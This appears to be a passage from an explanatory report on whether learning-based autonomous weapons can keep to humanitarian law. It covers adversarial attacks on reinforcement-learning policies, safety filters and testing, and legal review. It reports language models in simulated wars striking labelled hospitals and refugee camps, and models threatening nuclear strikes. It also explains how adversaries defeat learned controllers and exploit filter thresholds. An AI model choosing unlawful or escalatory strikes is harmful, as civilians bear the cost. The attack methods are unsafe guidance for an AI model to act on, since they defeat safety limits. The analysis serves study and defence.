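A runtime filter can keep a weapon out of a forbidden area on the way to any target, because the area's boundaries are the same whatever the mission. The weapon's policy therefore does not have to generalize perfectly for this rule. A filter for proportionality needs new information for every mission, because the military advantage differs with each target.

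### Language models that choose targets

Only one of the three experiments deals with targeting law, and it uses language models as military planners. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* ran 90 simulated conflicts with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1. In each run, one model played all six fictional states for 14 turns. Each state could take up to three actions per turn from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes.

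Fifteen of the actions were strikes, five each on military, dual-use and civilian targets. The civilian targets were an airport, a refugee camp, a religious gathering, a hospital and a residential city. Dual-use targets, such as bridges and power plants, serve both civilians and armed forces, so attacking them can be lawful. The benchmark therefore counts strikes on dual-use targets separately and treats only strikes on civilian targets as apparent breaches of distinction.

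| Model | Civilian strikes per run | Runs with at least one civilian strike | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 | 67% | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 | About 33% | 16.8 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 | 17% | 14.8 |

Each run allowed up to 252 actions, so civilian strikes were a small share of that maximum. The difference between LLaMA-3.1's and Gemini-2.5's averages was statistically significant, but GPT-4o's average was not clearly different from either.

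The benchmark also assigns each civilian or dual-use strike an expected number of deaths, averaged from three historical attacks of that type. These estimates range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. Across all models, the average rose from 16.5 expected deaths per strike in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Civilian strikes also became more frequent as the conflicts went on, and a short test would have missed much of both increases.

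The study tested for regional bias by setting the same crisis in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe or the Middle East and changing nothing else. The number of civilian strikes did not differ significantly between regions, but there were some differences in dual-use strikes. Gemini-2.5 made 82 percent more of them in the Middle East and 56 percent more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea. LLaMA-3.1 made 48 percent more in Eastern Europe than in the South China Sea.

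The result for civilian strikes is weak evidence that region makes no difference, because each model had only ten runs per region. The regions also differed only in how the prompt framed them, so the models did not have to interpret unfamiliar clothing, vehicles or customs, which would be the main difficulty for a weapon used among a new population.

The models did not have to recognize civilians, because the list of actions named the hospital and the refugee camp. The models sometimes attacked these sites anyway. A simple filter on the target's label would prevent such choices, but better sensors would not. In real use, there would also be errors about the facts. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) warns that language models can present false information confidently, which threatens a military's ability to tell lawful targets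 from protected people.

The benchmark also lacked a comparison with human planners, and half of the available actions were strikes, which may have encouraged aggression. Nobody had trained the models with penalties for unlawful strikes, so their behavior provides little evidence about whether a rule learned in one theater still holds in another. It does show that a general-purpose model can choose an openly labeled civilian target when the scenario gives it a reason to fight.

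All three models are now old, and nobody seems to have published results for newer ones on the same benchmark. Related tests cover newer models. *WARBENCH* (2026) tests language models under extreme situational stress for blind spots about international law, but it is a different benchmark, so its scores cannot show whether civilian strikes have become rarer. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) describes war games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash threatened nuclear strikes in 95 percent of the scenarios. This result measures escalation rather than choice of targets, but it gives no reason to assume that newer models are more restrained.

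### How far a new population resembles a new patient

Of the three studies, the diabetes study is the closest to the case of a penalty-trained weapon used among unfamiliar people. In both cases, the policy gets the same kinds of observations as before, but they now have different implications. A dose that was right for the training patient may be too large for the next one, just as the pickup truck in the earlier example was far more likely to indicate a civilian in the new region. The table compares the two cases.

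| | New patient | New civilian population |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | How glucose responds to insulin and food | What vehicles, clothes and movements imply about people |
| What later readings reveal | How the patient responded to each dose | Often nothing about who was a civilian |
| What the limit applies to | A glucose level that a sensor measures | A legal status that no sensor measures |
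| Whether a mistake can be corrected | Often, with food or another dose | Not after the strike |
| Whether doing nothing is safe | No, glucose can drift out of range | Usually, unless the weapon is protecting someone |

Some features of a population do behave much like a patient's response to insulin. The number of people in a typical house and the hours when a market is crowded both affect how much harm a strike would do, and an armed force could measure both locally. A filter that forecast civilian harm from such data could correct a policy trained on emptier houses, roughly as the glucose forecasts corrected policies trained on one patient.

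Civilian status is different because there is rarely feedback on whether the weapon's classification was right. A glucose monitor takes a reading every five minutes, or about 2,000 over a seven-day test, and each one helps show how the patient's body works. After a drone destroys a truck, there may never be a reliable report of who was inside. Even a correct report could soon be out of date, as with the ICRC's bus.

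A calculation shows how much feedback a filter might need. Suppose it estimates the chance that a truck carries a civilian by combining local reports with its training record, and that it gives the record the weight of 100 trucks, two of them with civilians. After n confirmed reports from the new region, where the true share is 30 percent, its estimate would on average be

(2 + 0.3n) / (100 + n)

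With the original penalty of 100, firing stops being worthwhile once the estimated chance that a truck carries civilians passes 9.1 percent, which takes 34 reports. If the reports came from observers on the ground before the weapon arrived, the filter could block the strikes from the start. If they came from the weapon's own strikes, about ten of the 34 trucks it hit would have carried civilians. Giving the training record the weight of only ten trucks would cut the number of reports needed to four, but a few unusual trucks could then shift the estimate in the wrong direction.

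Local observers would be a better source if their reports were accurate and the trucks they saw were typical. Developers would still have to retest the filter after changing its estimates, so they could not update it during an attack.

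## Opponents who change tactics or exploit the rules

Unlike new terrain or new populations, which cause a policy to fail by accident, an opponent looks for situations in which it fails and then recreates them. A good average record is therefore a poor guide to how the policy will perform against such an opponent. To take invented numbers, suppose a weapon always fires on civilians in one unusual arrangement of people, vehicles and light, which occurs once in a million encounters. This adds 0.0001 percentage points to its violation rate, far too little to detect in ordinary testing, but an enemy who discovers the arrangement can stage it every day.

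Usually the enemy wants the weapon to miss or hold fire. Sometimes an unlawful strike helps the enemy more, because it reduces political support for the attacker. Minimax-regret training, described earlier, also uses an adversary, but that adversary can only choose among situations the simulator can produce.

### Opponents trained to beat one policy

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) showed how well such a search can work. In one game, a simulated humanoid robot tries to run past a blocker to a finish line. The runner had trained for at least 680 million steps through self-play, here meaning practice against earlier versions of its opponent. The researchers then stopped the runner's learning and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps.

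The new blocker won 86 percent of games, compared with 47 percent for an ordinary blocker, although it never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without any contact. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 percent of games, so the blocker had been winning because the runner reacted badly to observing its position.

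Mere strangeness does not explain this result. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp were also unlike anything in the runner's training, yet they won less than 1 percent of games. A developer who tested the runner only against odd but aimless opponents would have judged it robust. (In a penalty-kick game, aimless opponents won 30 to 50 percent of the time, so novelty alone can be enough in some tasks.)

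The method did not always work. In a sumo game, where a robot loses by falling over, the trained adversaries outdid ordinary opponents against only one of three victims. They did much worse in a four-legged version, where the adversary controlled fewer of the numbers its victim observed. The four-legged result is not very reassuring for weapons, since people on a battlefield control much of what a camera records of them, including their clothes, vehicles and movements.

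### Superhuman Go programs

The humanoid robots were not especially skilled, so greater skill might have protected them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained attackers with less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo, and the attackers won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. The attackers lost to human amateurs. Human experts could learn the winning strategy and use it against several Go programs without a computer's help.

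The researchers removed the first weakness with a simple fixed rule that prohibited the losing move until it could no longer change the result. They then trained another attacker, which found a different weakness and won about 96 percent of games against the patched program. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, this second weakness was much harder to remove. By May 2023, months of extra training had enabled KataGo to beat the original attacker in 94 percent of games, even without searching ahead.

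In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defenses and then trained new attackers against each. The amount of search varied between tests, so the table is more reliable for showing the overall pattern than for ranking the defenses.

| Defense | Games won by the original attacker | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on positions from the known attack | 0% | 92% |
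| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defense | A few percent | 90% |
| A different type of neural network | 2.5% | 78% |

Extra search helped the defended programs but did not make them safe from attack. At 65,536 search steps per move, the best attackers still won 56 percent of games against a 2024 version of the first program and 42 percent against the second program. Most of the new attacks were variants of the old one, with differences that people find trivial. The programs had apparently learned to handle particular examples without learning the general idea.

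Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. But a new attack also takes fairly little. For the first two defenses, it took at most about a quarter of the computing spent on the defended program. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified robustness, describes the same cycle across machine learning, in which each defense is designed for a specific attack and does not usually stop others.

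Nobody seems to have published a Go defense since then that withstands newly trained attackers. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in July 2026 after studying its play for months. Shin had a two-stone head start, though some analysts had thought he might need as many as six. According to the article, he relied on patient territorial play rather than a trick, and he observed that KataGo avoids desperate risks even when it is behind. Three handicap games are weak evidence, but they suggest that an opponent can also exploit predictable habits that are not blunders.

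Newer work has found similar weaknesses outside Go. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an agent for a cooperative cooking game scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with a partner trained to expose its weaknesses. Some of the paper's training methods produced more robust agents in another game. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that an existing defense worked in one-on-one contests if the defender already knew the attacker, but that robustness collapsed when the attackers retrained and their number changed.

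Most of these attackers could practice against a frozen copy of their victim as often as they liked. To do the same, an enemy would need a captured weapon or a good imitation of one. There are good legal reasons to freeze a weapon's policy, but doing so gives such an enemy a fixed target. If every weapon of a type runs the same policy, a trick that works on one should work on all.

### Safety limits under disturbed observations

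The Go attackers beat KataGo without making it break a rule. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) measured rule-breaking directly in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*. They took simulated robots trained to keep rule violations under a set limit and slightly altered the numbers each policy received about its surroundings and motion, leaving the physical situation unchanged. In the "run" tasks, a robot earns reward for speed but must stay under a speed limit and between two boundaries. In the "circle" tasks, it must stay inside a safe zone.

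The table shows the average cost per episode when the alterations were chosen to cause as many violations as possible. The adversarially trained policies had encountered the same kind of alteration during training.

| Task | Ordinary training, undisturbed | Ordinary training, disturbed | Adversarial training, disturbed | Undisturbed reward, ordinary / adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 0.2 | 184 | 0.0 | 561 / 506 |
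| Four-legged robot, run | 1.3 | 66 | 2.2 | 703 / 615 |
| Car, circle | 1.3 | 39 | 1.4 | 447 / 270 |
| Drone, circle | 4.6 | 24 | 0.9 | 707 / 310 |

Adversarial training removed most of the added violations but reduced reward by anywhere from about a tenth to more than half. It protected less well against a disturbance not used in training. When Liu and colleagues chose alterations to raise the robot's reward instead of its cost, the last two policies had costs of 9 and 11.

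That second disturbance is worrying for weapons. It pushed the ordinary car policy to a cost of 184 while raising its reward from 561 to 625, because speeding earns reward. A commander who watched only mission results would have seen an improvement. The policy was easy to push over the limit because, as in the simulation-to-reality experiments, the best-scoring policy uses its whole cost budget.

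A later study, *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026), tested the same kind of adversarial training against disturbances that build up over time. Policies trained with the older method had average costs of 25 and 29 in two of four tasks, and the study's new method reduced these to 3.8 and 1.6. Against the older kind of disturbance, however, the new policies had somewhat higher costs than the older policies in all four tasks.

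*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports less consistent results. Under the paper's disturbance, two adversarially trained policies had costs of about 66 on a car task, against 97 for an ordinary policy. On a drone task they did worse than the ordinary policy, with costs of 108 and 210 against 66. Policies trained to respond similarly to similar observations did better, and the best of them had a cost of 0.8 on the car task and zero on the drone task. Liu and colleagues had found that approach inferior to adversarial training, so the ranking of defenses depends on the opponent. Fan and colleagues tested only one policy per defense and task, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

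They also tested a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. Their disturbance, designed without access to the policy's internals, drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs. Random disturbances of the same size did not do so in any of five runs. The disturbance was applied inside the robot's perception software, so an enemy would have to break into a weapon's systems or find something in the physical scene that had the same effect.

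### When the weapon's compliance is what the enemy exploits

An enemy can exploit a weapon's lawful behavior without making the weapon malfunction. If a drone never fires near hospitals, for example, the enemy can protect a rocket launcher by putting it in a hospital's parking lot. Additional Protocol I covers this kind of abuse and imposes duties on both sides.

| Tactic | What the law forbids the opponent | What it still requires of the attacker |
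|---|---|---|
| Human shields | Using the presence or movements of civilians to protect military objectives (Art. 51(7)) | Respect the rules protecting civilians, including proportionality and precautions (Arts 51(8), 57) |
| Feigned surrender | Killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by this means (Art. 37) | Spare people who really surrender, as long as they do not fight on or try to escape (Art. 41) |
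| Misuse of the red cross or red crescent | Any improper use of the emblem (Art. 38) | Respect real medical units, and warn one that is being used to harm the enemy before attacking it (Art. 13) |

An opponent's violation does not release the attacker from its own legal obligations. Civilians whom an enemy forces to stand on a bridge remain civilians, although lawyers disagree about how to treat people who shield a target voluntarily. One false surrender does not remove the protection of the next soldier who raises his hands. A tank with a red cross painted on it is still a military objective, but the attacker has to establish that it is a tank rather than a medical vehicle.

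Article 37 allows camouflage, decoys and false information, so designers have to expect these even from an enemy who obeys the law. Its ban on perfidy applies to killing, injuring or capturing an adversary, so as worded it may not protect uncrewed weapons such as drones. If it doesn't, soldiers would be more tempted to pretend to surrender to a drone and then shoot it down.

A weapon that complies with the law will sometimes be at a disadvantage against these tactics, as soldiers who comply are, and the law accepts that disadvantage. Designers can reduce it by letting the weapon wait, look from another angle or ask a person to decide. These are better responses than giving less weight to signs that a person or object is protected.

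### Whether a filter or a learned policy is harder to exploit

An enemy can probe either one, but a filter is easier to work out because it applies the same explicit rule every time. With the threshold of 0.5 from the earlier proportionality test, a filter blocks a strike on a target with an advantage score of 8 if expected harm exceeds 4. An enemy who learns the threshold knows roughly how many civilians to keep nearby. Keeping the threshold secret helps for a while, but the enemy can learn more about it from each strike the weapon declines.

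The filter's advantage is that its designers can sometimes prove what it will do under the worst conditions within a stated range. A shield can allow for sensor errors, for instance. The water-tank shield kept the inflow valve from opening above 93 liters. If the gauge can be wrong by up to 2 liters, the shield can block the valve at readings above 91, and the tank stays safe. A drone whose position reading may be off by up to 30 meters can likewise treat its boundary as 30 meters closer, and designers can add similar margins to barrier-function filters. But if false satellite signals shift that reading by 500 meters, the proof no longer applies.

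Learned policies can have guarantees too, but these weaken quickly. Liu and colleagues prove that

C_disturbed ≤ d + 2LεC_m × [1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²] × [p + γ/(1 − γ)]

Here d is the budget, which the policy meets when undisturbed, ε is the largest allowed change in the observation, and L measures how strongly the policy's action probabilities react to such a change. C_m is the highest cost of one step, and p is the highest chance of entering an unsafe state in one step. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, and C_m and p both equal to 1, the bound allows about 2 units of cost above the budget if a disturbance can shift the action probabilities by at most 0.01 percent (Lε = 0.0001). At 0.1 percent it allows 28. At 1 percent it allows about 990, which guarantees nothing because the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100.

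Another approach is adversarial training, which trains a policy against the most harmful disturbance within a given size limit. If the policy stays within budget under that disturbance, it does so under every other disturbance within the limit. But training only approximates the most harmful one. In one task, Xu and colleagues' disturbances raised the cost of a policy trained against the older kind from 9 to 25, even though both kinds had the same size limit.

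Neither type of guarantee helps much with judging civilian status. Designers can state how far off a position reading might be, but they have no comparable way to list everything an enemy might wear, drive or pretend to be. If a filter uses a trained classifier to make these judgments, an attacker can search it for weaknesses just as it can search the policy. The Go results favor fixed rules where they are possible, since the hard-coded rule closed one weakness completely, but the attacker then searched for others.

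### Retraining in the field

Letting a weapon adapt to an enemy's new tactics may still leave it vulnerable to other tactics. Gleave and colleagues retrained their runner against the blocker that had beaten it, and the blocker's win rate fell from 87 to about 10 percent. But the retrained runner no longer played well against ordinary opponents. Retraining against both kinds of opponent mostly prevented this, though the ordinary blocker still won 57 percent of games, up from 48. New blockers trained against either retrained runner won at least as often as the original adversary had. They won by tripping the runner instead, so the retraining may have protected against the first type of attack.

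For a weapon, the thing it forgets might be a legal rule. Field data would also be lopsided, because an army always knows when it has lost a drone but may never learn that the drone killed someone who was surrendering. Suppose that a share q of apparent surrenders are false. Firing on a false one earns 10 points, firing on a real one loses 100, and holding fire at a false one loses the drone, worth 50 points. Firing then pays when

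10q − 100(1 − q) > −50q

which means when q is above 62.5 percent. Now suppose that the army records only one in ten wrongful strikes and the others score zero. The average penalty drops from 100 to 10, and firing pays once q passes about 14 percent. A few well-publicized false surrenders could be enough to teach the weapon to shoot people who give up, although the law protecting them has not changed.

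The enemy could also influence the data by staging incidents that make signs of protection look unreliable. Developers would do better to retrain between operations, which also avoids the ICRC's objection to changes during an attack. They could use a simulator that adds the enemy's new tactics but keeps the full penalties and plenty of genuine surrenders, civilians and medical vehicles. They could also keep the legal limits in a separate filter that retraining cannot alter. However, the enemy may have changed tactics again by the time the new version is ready.

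## How much testing could establish before a new battlefield

A clean test record can show that a weapon's violation rate is probably low, but it cannot show that the rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no violations in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

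| Trials without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate | Violations at that rate in 10,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 19% | 1,900 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The Guardrails flights had 14 test points, which were not random samples of ordinary flying. Even if they had been, the failure rate could still be almost one in five after 14 successes, at 95 percent confidence. With 3,000 trials and no violations, the 95 percent upper bound on the violation rate is 0.1 percent, and a single violation raises it to about 0.16 percent.

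### When 3,000 trials count for less

The bound holds only for conditions like those in the trials. In the earlier example, crowded streets made up 1 percent of encounters in training and 30 percent in a town. A test of 3,000 encounters with the training mix includes only about 30 in crowded streets, so even if it finds no violations, the violation rate there could still be as high as about 10 percent. In the town, crowded streets alone could then push the overall violation rate to 3 percent, thirty times the test's overall bound of 0.1 percent. Developers can get a much lower bound by running millions of simulated trials, but that bound applies only to the simulated conditions.

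Similar trials also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. Suppose testers run 50 trials in each of 60 simulated villages, and the policy either handles a village correctly every time or fails there every time. The 3,000 results then count as only 60 independent ones, and the bound is about 5 percent.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that some policy will pass by luck. A policy with a true violation rate of 0.1 percent has a 5 percent chance of completing 3,000 trials without a violation. If developers try 20 such policies, the chance that at least one does so is 64 percent. A weapon that developers retrain for each campaign will go through many tests, so the accepted chance of error has to cover all of them together.

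### Dejavu: testing a policy before it acts

Real trials of an unproven weapon are dangerous. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, propose a test that avoids them. Their method, Dejavu, estimates a new policy's cost from the records of an older policy that already works safely in the same place:

1. The older policy, called the baseline, runs in the real environment while software records its situations, actions and costs.
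2. Developers train a candidate in a simulator, starting from the baseline and penalizing large departures from it. They then freeze the candidate.
3. The software reweights the baseline's records to estimate what the candidate would have cost.
4. It calculates an upper bound on that cost. If the bound is within the budget, the candidate replaces the baseline. Otherwise the baseline keeps running and collecting records until the candidate passes or the test rejects it.

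The reweighting in step 3 uses the ratio

weight = chance that the candidate takes the action / chance that the baseline takes it

Suppose a baseline drone passes a hill on the left 80 percent of the time, with an average penalty of 1, and on the right 20 percent of the time, with an average penalty of 4. The candidate would go left 40 percent of the time and right 60 percent. Each left-hand record therefore gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and each right-hand record gets a weight of 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The candidate's estimated average penalty is 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 × 4 = 2.8, calculated without flying it. When a run has several steps, the software multiplies the weights for each step together.

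The upper bound comes from an imaginary series of bets that the candidate's cost is within budget:

new capital = old capital × (1 + λ(m − Y))

Y is the reweighted cost of one run and m is the budget, both scaled to between 0 and 1, and λ is the size of the bet. Capital grows when Y is below m. If the candidate's true average cost were over budget, the capital would tend to shrink, and the chance of it ever reaching 1/α would be at most α. Testers can therefore check after every batch of runs and stop as soon as the capital reaches 1/α. In the published experiments, α was about 1.9 percent for the first candidate, so its capital had to grow 53-fold.

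Later candidates get shares of the same allowance, so the chance of ever deploying an over-budget policy stays below 10 percent, however many updates follow. Of that 10 percent, 2.5 percentage points cover the risk that the original baseline was unsafe.

The proof does not require an accurate simulator. A poor one only produces candidates that need more records or fail the test. It does require that:

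- costs have a known maximum, and no weight exceeds a known cap
- developers do not use the current baseline's records to train or choose the candidate
- the original baseline is safe
- runs are independent, and the environment does not change

### What the Dejavu experiments found

Tangri and Calliess tried the method on a running robot with a speed limit, a robot navigating among hazards, and a small grid of ice. The "real" environments were also simulators, whose settings made the training simulator too optimistic by comparison. On the grid, for example, moves succeeded 50 percent of the time in training but only 30 to 40 percent in the test environment.

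Dejavu stayed within its failure allowance on all three tasks and earned more reward than the other safe methods. One of these was SPiDR, which penalizes disagreement between simulators and needed tuning for each environment. An algorithm that learned directly in the test environment earned the most reward but often exceeded its safety limit.

Each task was run 20 times, which is too few to confirm a 10 percent failure rate by observation. Even 20 runs without a failure would support only a failure rate below 14 percent, so most of the assurance comes from the proof.

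One of the proof's assumptions did not fully hold because some weights exceeded the cap. The software cuts these down to the cap, which makes the candidate look safer than it is. On average, 80 percent of the total weight remained on the running task, 92 percent on the navigation task and 98 percent on the grid. On the first two tasks, each percentage point lost evenly across a run could hide up to one unit of cost, and the cost limits were only 5 and 8. Separate evaluations of the deployed policies still found the method within its allowance.

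The test also needs a lot of data, which Tangri and Calliess call its main limitation. To assess up to 50 candidates, it used an average of 9.6 million steps in the test environment on one robot task and 8.7 million on the other, or roughly 9,000 runs each. On the grid, it used 0.8 million steps.

### Dejavu's assumptions on a new battlefield

Dejavu requires a baseline that is safe in the new region, and a good record in the old region does not establish that. A weapon that never fires would be safe almost anywhere, but its records would contain no strikes from which to predict the effects of a candidate's strikes. Crewed weapons would provide such records, but Dejavu's reweighting requires the exact probability of each action, which nobody can calculate for a human crew.

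The baseline must also sometimes take the actions the candidate would take. Suppose that, in the region where 30 percent of the pickup trucks carry civilians, the baseline fires on 1 percent of the trucks and the candidate would fire on all of them. Each recorded strike should then count 100 times, but the experiments capped weights at about 2.7. The estimated rate of civilian hits would be 0.01 × 0.3 × 2.7, or about 0.8 percent of encounters, when the true figure is 30 percent. Testers who checked the total weight after capping would notice the problem, because only about 3 percent would remain. They would still not have a usable estimate, and they would have obtained their records by firing on trucks that might hold civilians.

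Measuring civilian harm reliably may be the hardest requirement to meet. If an army records only one in ten wrongful strikes, a candidate system whose true rate of wrongful strikes is 1 percent appears to have a rate of 0.1 percent. It could pass a test with a limit of 0.2 percent even though its true rate is five times that limit. Some harm also appears late. The ICRC includes foreseeable indirect effects in proportionality, however long after the strike or far away they occur. A damaged water plant may therefore add to the harm from a strike months after the test has ended.

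NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* mentions a Pentagon investigation into a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. The test would have to count strikes with deaths on that scale, which attract inquiries, as well as strikes that may never be investigated, such as one that destroys a truck on a rural road.

A stricter budget requires more data. Suppose each mission involves one decision, a wrongful strike counts as 1 unit of harm, and the budget is 0.1 percent. With a 5 percent allowance for error and the same cap on weights, Tangri and Calliess's formula requires at least 16,000 baseline missions to approve even a candidate that would never hit a civilian. Testing the candidate directly would require 3,000. With a budget of zero, no amount of data is enough, because the upper bound on harm never reaches zero.

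At 50 missions a day, 16,000 missions would take almost 11 months. The method assumes that the environment stays the same, but in that time the front may move, civilians may flee and the enemy may learn to imitate civilians. Tangri and Calliess leave changing environments to future work.

Dejavu is better suited to limits that instruments can measure, such as staying inside an assigned area or keeping a minimum distance from other aircraft. These rules often have a safe baseline, and software can record a breach immediately.

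For targeting, armed forces could instead run the frozen candidate over the new area with its weapons disabled and record every strike it proposes. Observers would then determine whom each strike would have hit. If they checked 3,000 proposals and found none unlawful, the 3/n bound would apply to the actual place and its people, as long as the proposals were independent and the observers judged them correctly. The test would not show how people would behave once the weapon started firing, or how an enemy would try to deceive it.

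### Legal review under Article 36

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts these reviews itself and does not have to publish them.

According to the ICRC, reviewers must be satisfied that an autonomous weapon is lawful in its normal or expected circumstances of use. That requires them to understand how it works and to be able to predict and explain its behavior. With a learning system, they can examine several things:

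- the penalties in training, and the tolerance for civilian harm they imply
- the simulator's range of people, vehicles and places, and how its programmers labeled them
- violation counts with the runtime filter on and off
- results on scenes that separate the intended rule from likely proxies
- the limits on where, when and against what the weapon may operate

Reviewers depend on tests to predict how the weapon will respond to a person unlike anyone in its training data, because they can learn little about this from the network's weights.

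A state must review a weapon again if a modification changes the weapon's function or effects. The ICRC applies this standard to machine learning that changes how a weapon selects or engages targets. The table shows how the standard might apply to some of the changes discussed in earlier sections.

| Change | Is the weapon modified? | Case for a new review |
|---|---|---|
| Developers retrain the policy against new enemy tactics | Yes | Strong, since retraining can change which targets it selects |
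| Engineers loosen the filter's threshold | Yes | Strong, since strikes it used to block will go through |
| The policy keeps learning between missions | Yes, repeatedly | Strong after every relevant change |
| The same weapon moves from a desert to a town | No | Less clear, unless the first review excluded towns |

A duty to review a weapon again when it is modified does not cover the move to a town well, because the violation rate can rise even if the code stays the same. The original review covered only the circumstances its reviewers expected, so the sensible reading is that a materially different setting requires a new review. This would be much easier to enforce if reviews named the approved settings instead of approving the weapon in general.

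Even a valid review does not make a particular attack lawful. The ICRC distinguishes weapons that are indiscriminate by nature from lawful weapons used indiscriminately. A user who activates an approved weapon without knowing what else in the area might trigger it would still be launching an indiscriminate attack.

### The ICRC's case for strict limits

The ICRC wants a treaty banning unpredictable autonomous weapons, whose functioning and effects a user cannot understand, predict and explain. Under its proposal, users must be able to predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty", and the ICRC lists weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to fail this test. Freezing the trained network answers the objection to weapons that change during an attack, but it can still be hard to understand how the network reaches its decisions.

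A low violation rate in tests might not satisfy the ICRC, because it gives a probability but does not explain why the weapon would strike one truck and not the next. The ICRC doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects of swarms, whose behavior people can predict only as probabilities. If the same reasoning applies to a single learned policy, 3,000 trials without a violation would be evidence in the policy's favor but would not be conclusive.

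The ICRC would also ban autonomous weapons that target people. It would restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars, and to places without civilians. It would limit the area, the duration and the number of strikes. Users would need to be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time, as far as feasible. Where they could not, the weapon would have to destroy or neutralize itself.

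These limits make testing easier by reducing the range of situations the trials must represent. A weapon that attacks only radars in an empty stretch of coast may meet a few dozen kinds of object, and testers can sample each one many times. A cap on strikes also limits the harm from anything the tests missed. In the truck example, a cap of two strikes before a human check would reduce the expected number of civilian hits from six to 0.6.

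Older treaties use similar limits. A 1907 convention requires some naval mines to become harmless once the user loses control of them. The 2008 treaty on cluster munitions exempts weapons with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each one detects and engages a single target and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation features. Inspectors can verify such features by examining the weapon, without predicting battlefield conditions.

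### The argument for judging weapons by their results

In *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, Hua (2020) argues that human control could become unnecessary for complying with humanitarian law, or even make compliance worse. Learning systems can process far more data than people, and faster, so requiring human approval for every attack might lead to civilian deaths. Hua doubts that existing law sets a floor on how closely people must control these weapons.

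Hua builds on a test proposed by the legal scholar Alan Schuller, under which the law requires no further human control during use if it is reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with IHL. Hua argues that since designers can program a learning system to pursue a goal, they should program it to make compliance as likely as possible, not just reasonably likely.

Like the ICRC's standard, this one depends on prediction. The two differ on whether a good record can make up for a lack of explanation, and on whether humans have to make the legal judgment themselves. Comparing weapons with soldiers is fair in principle, since soldiers make mistakes too and banning a more accurate weapon could increase civilian deaths.

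The evidence needed to compare soldiers' error rates with a weapon's does not yet exist. If soldiers hit the wrong person in 1 percent of encounters and a weapon did so in 0.5 percent, a conventional statistical test would need about 4,700 encounters per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Both sets of encounters would have to come from the same place and be equally difficult, and investigators would need to know who the targets really were. A result from one region would not establish which makes fewer errors in another.

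Hua also considers weapons that keep learning in the field. Every update would make the previous test results less relevant. Dejavu is designed for a sequence of updates, but it tests a frozen policy each time, so it would suit a weapon that improves between operations rather than one that learns during them.

### US and UN rules in late 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update DoD Directive 3000.09, its main directive on autonomous weapons, and required annual reviews after that, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI*. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon does not seem to have announced a new version.

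As of late June, the existing policy required reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to ensure that their design let commanders and operators exercise judgment, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon. This disagreement could make it unclear which systems must be reviewed.

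NSPM-11 requires national security AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and calls for testing. *Trump signs 'historic directive' on AI in National Security Enterprise* (Gokmen, 2026) reports that it also seeks to stop companies from disabling or modifying, without prior approval, any system that US forces depend on. This could help keep the version in use the same as the one reviewers examined, but a developer who discovered that a weapon had learned the wrong rule would also need permission to correct it.

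The Pentagon's plans allow for more autonomy. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, targeting doctrine revised in April says that US forces may need "completely autonomous systems" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. In September, the Pentagon announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to build and supply autonomous systems, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

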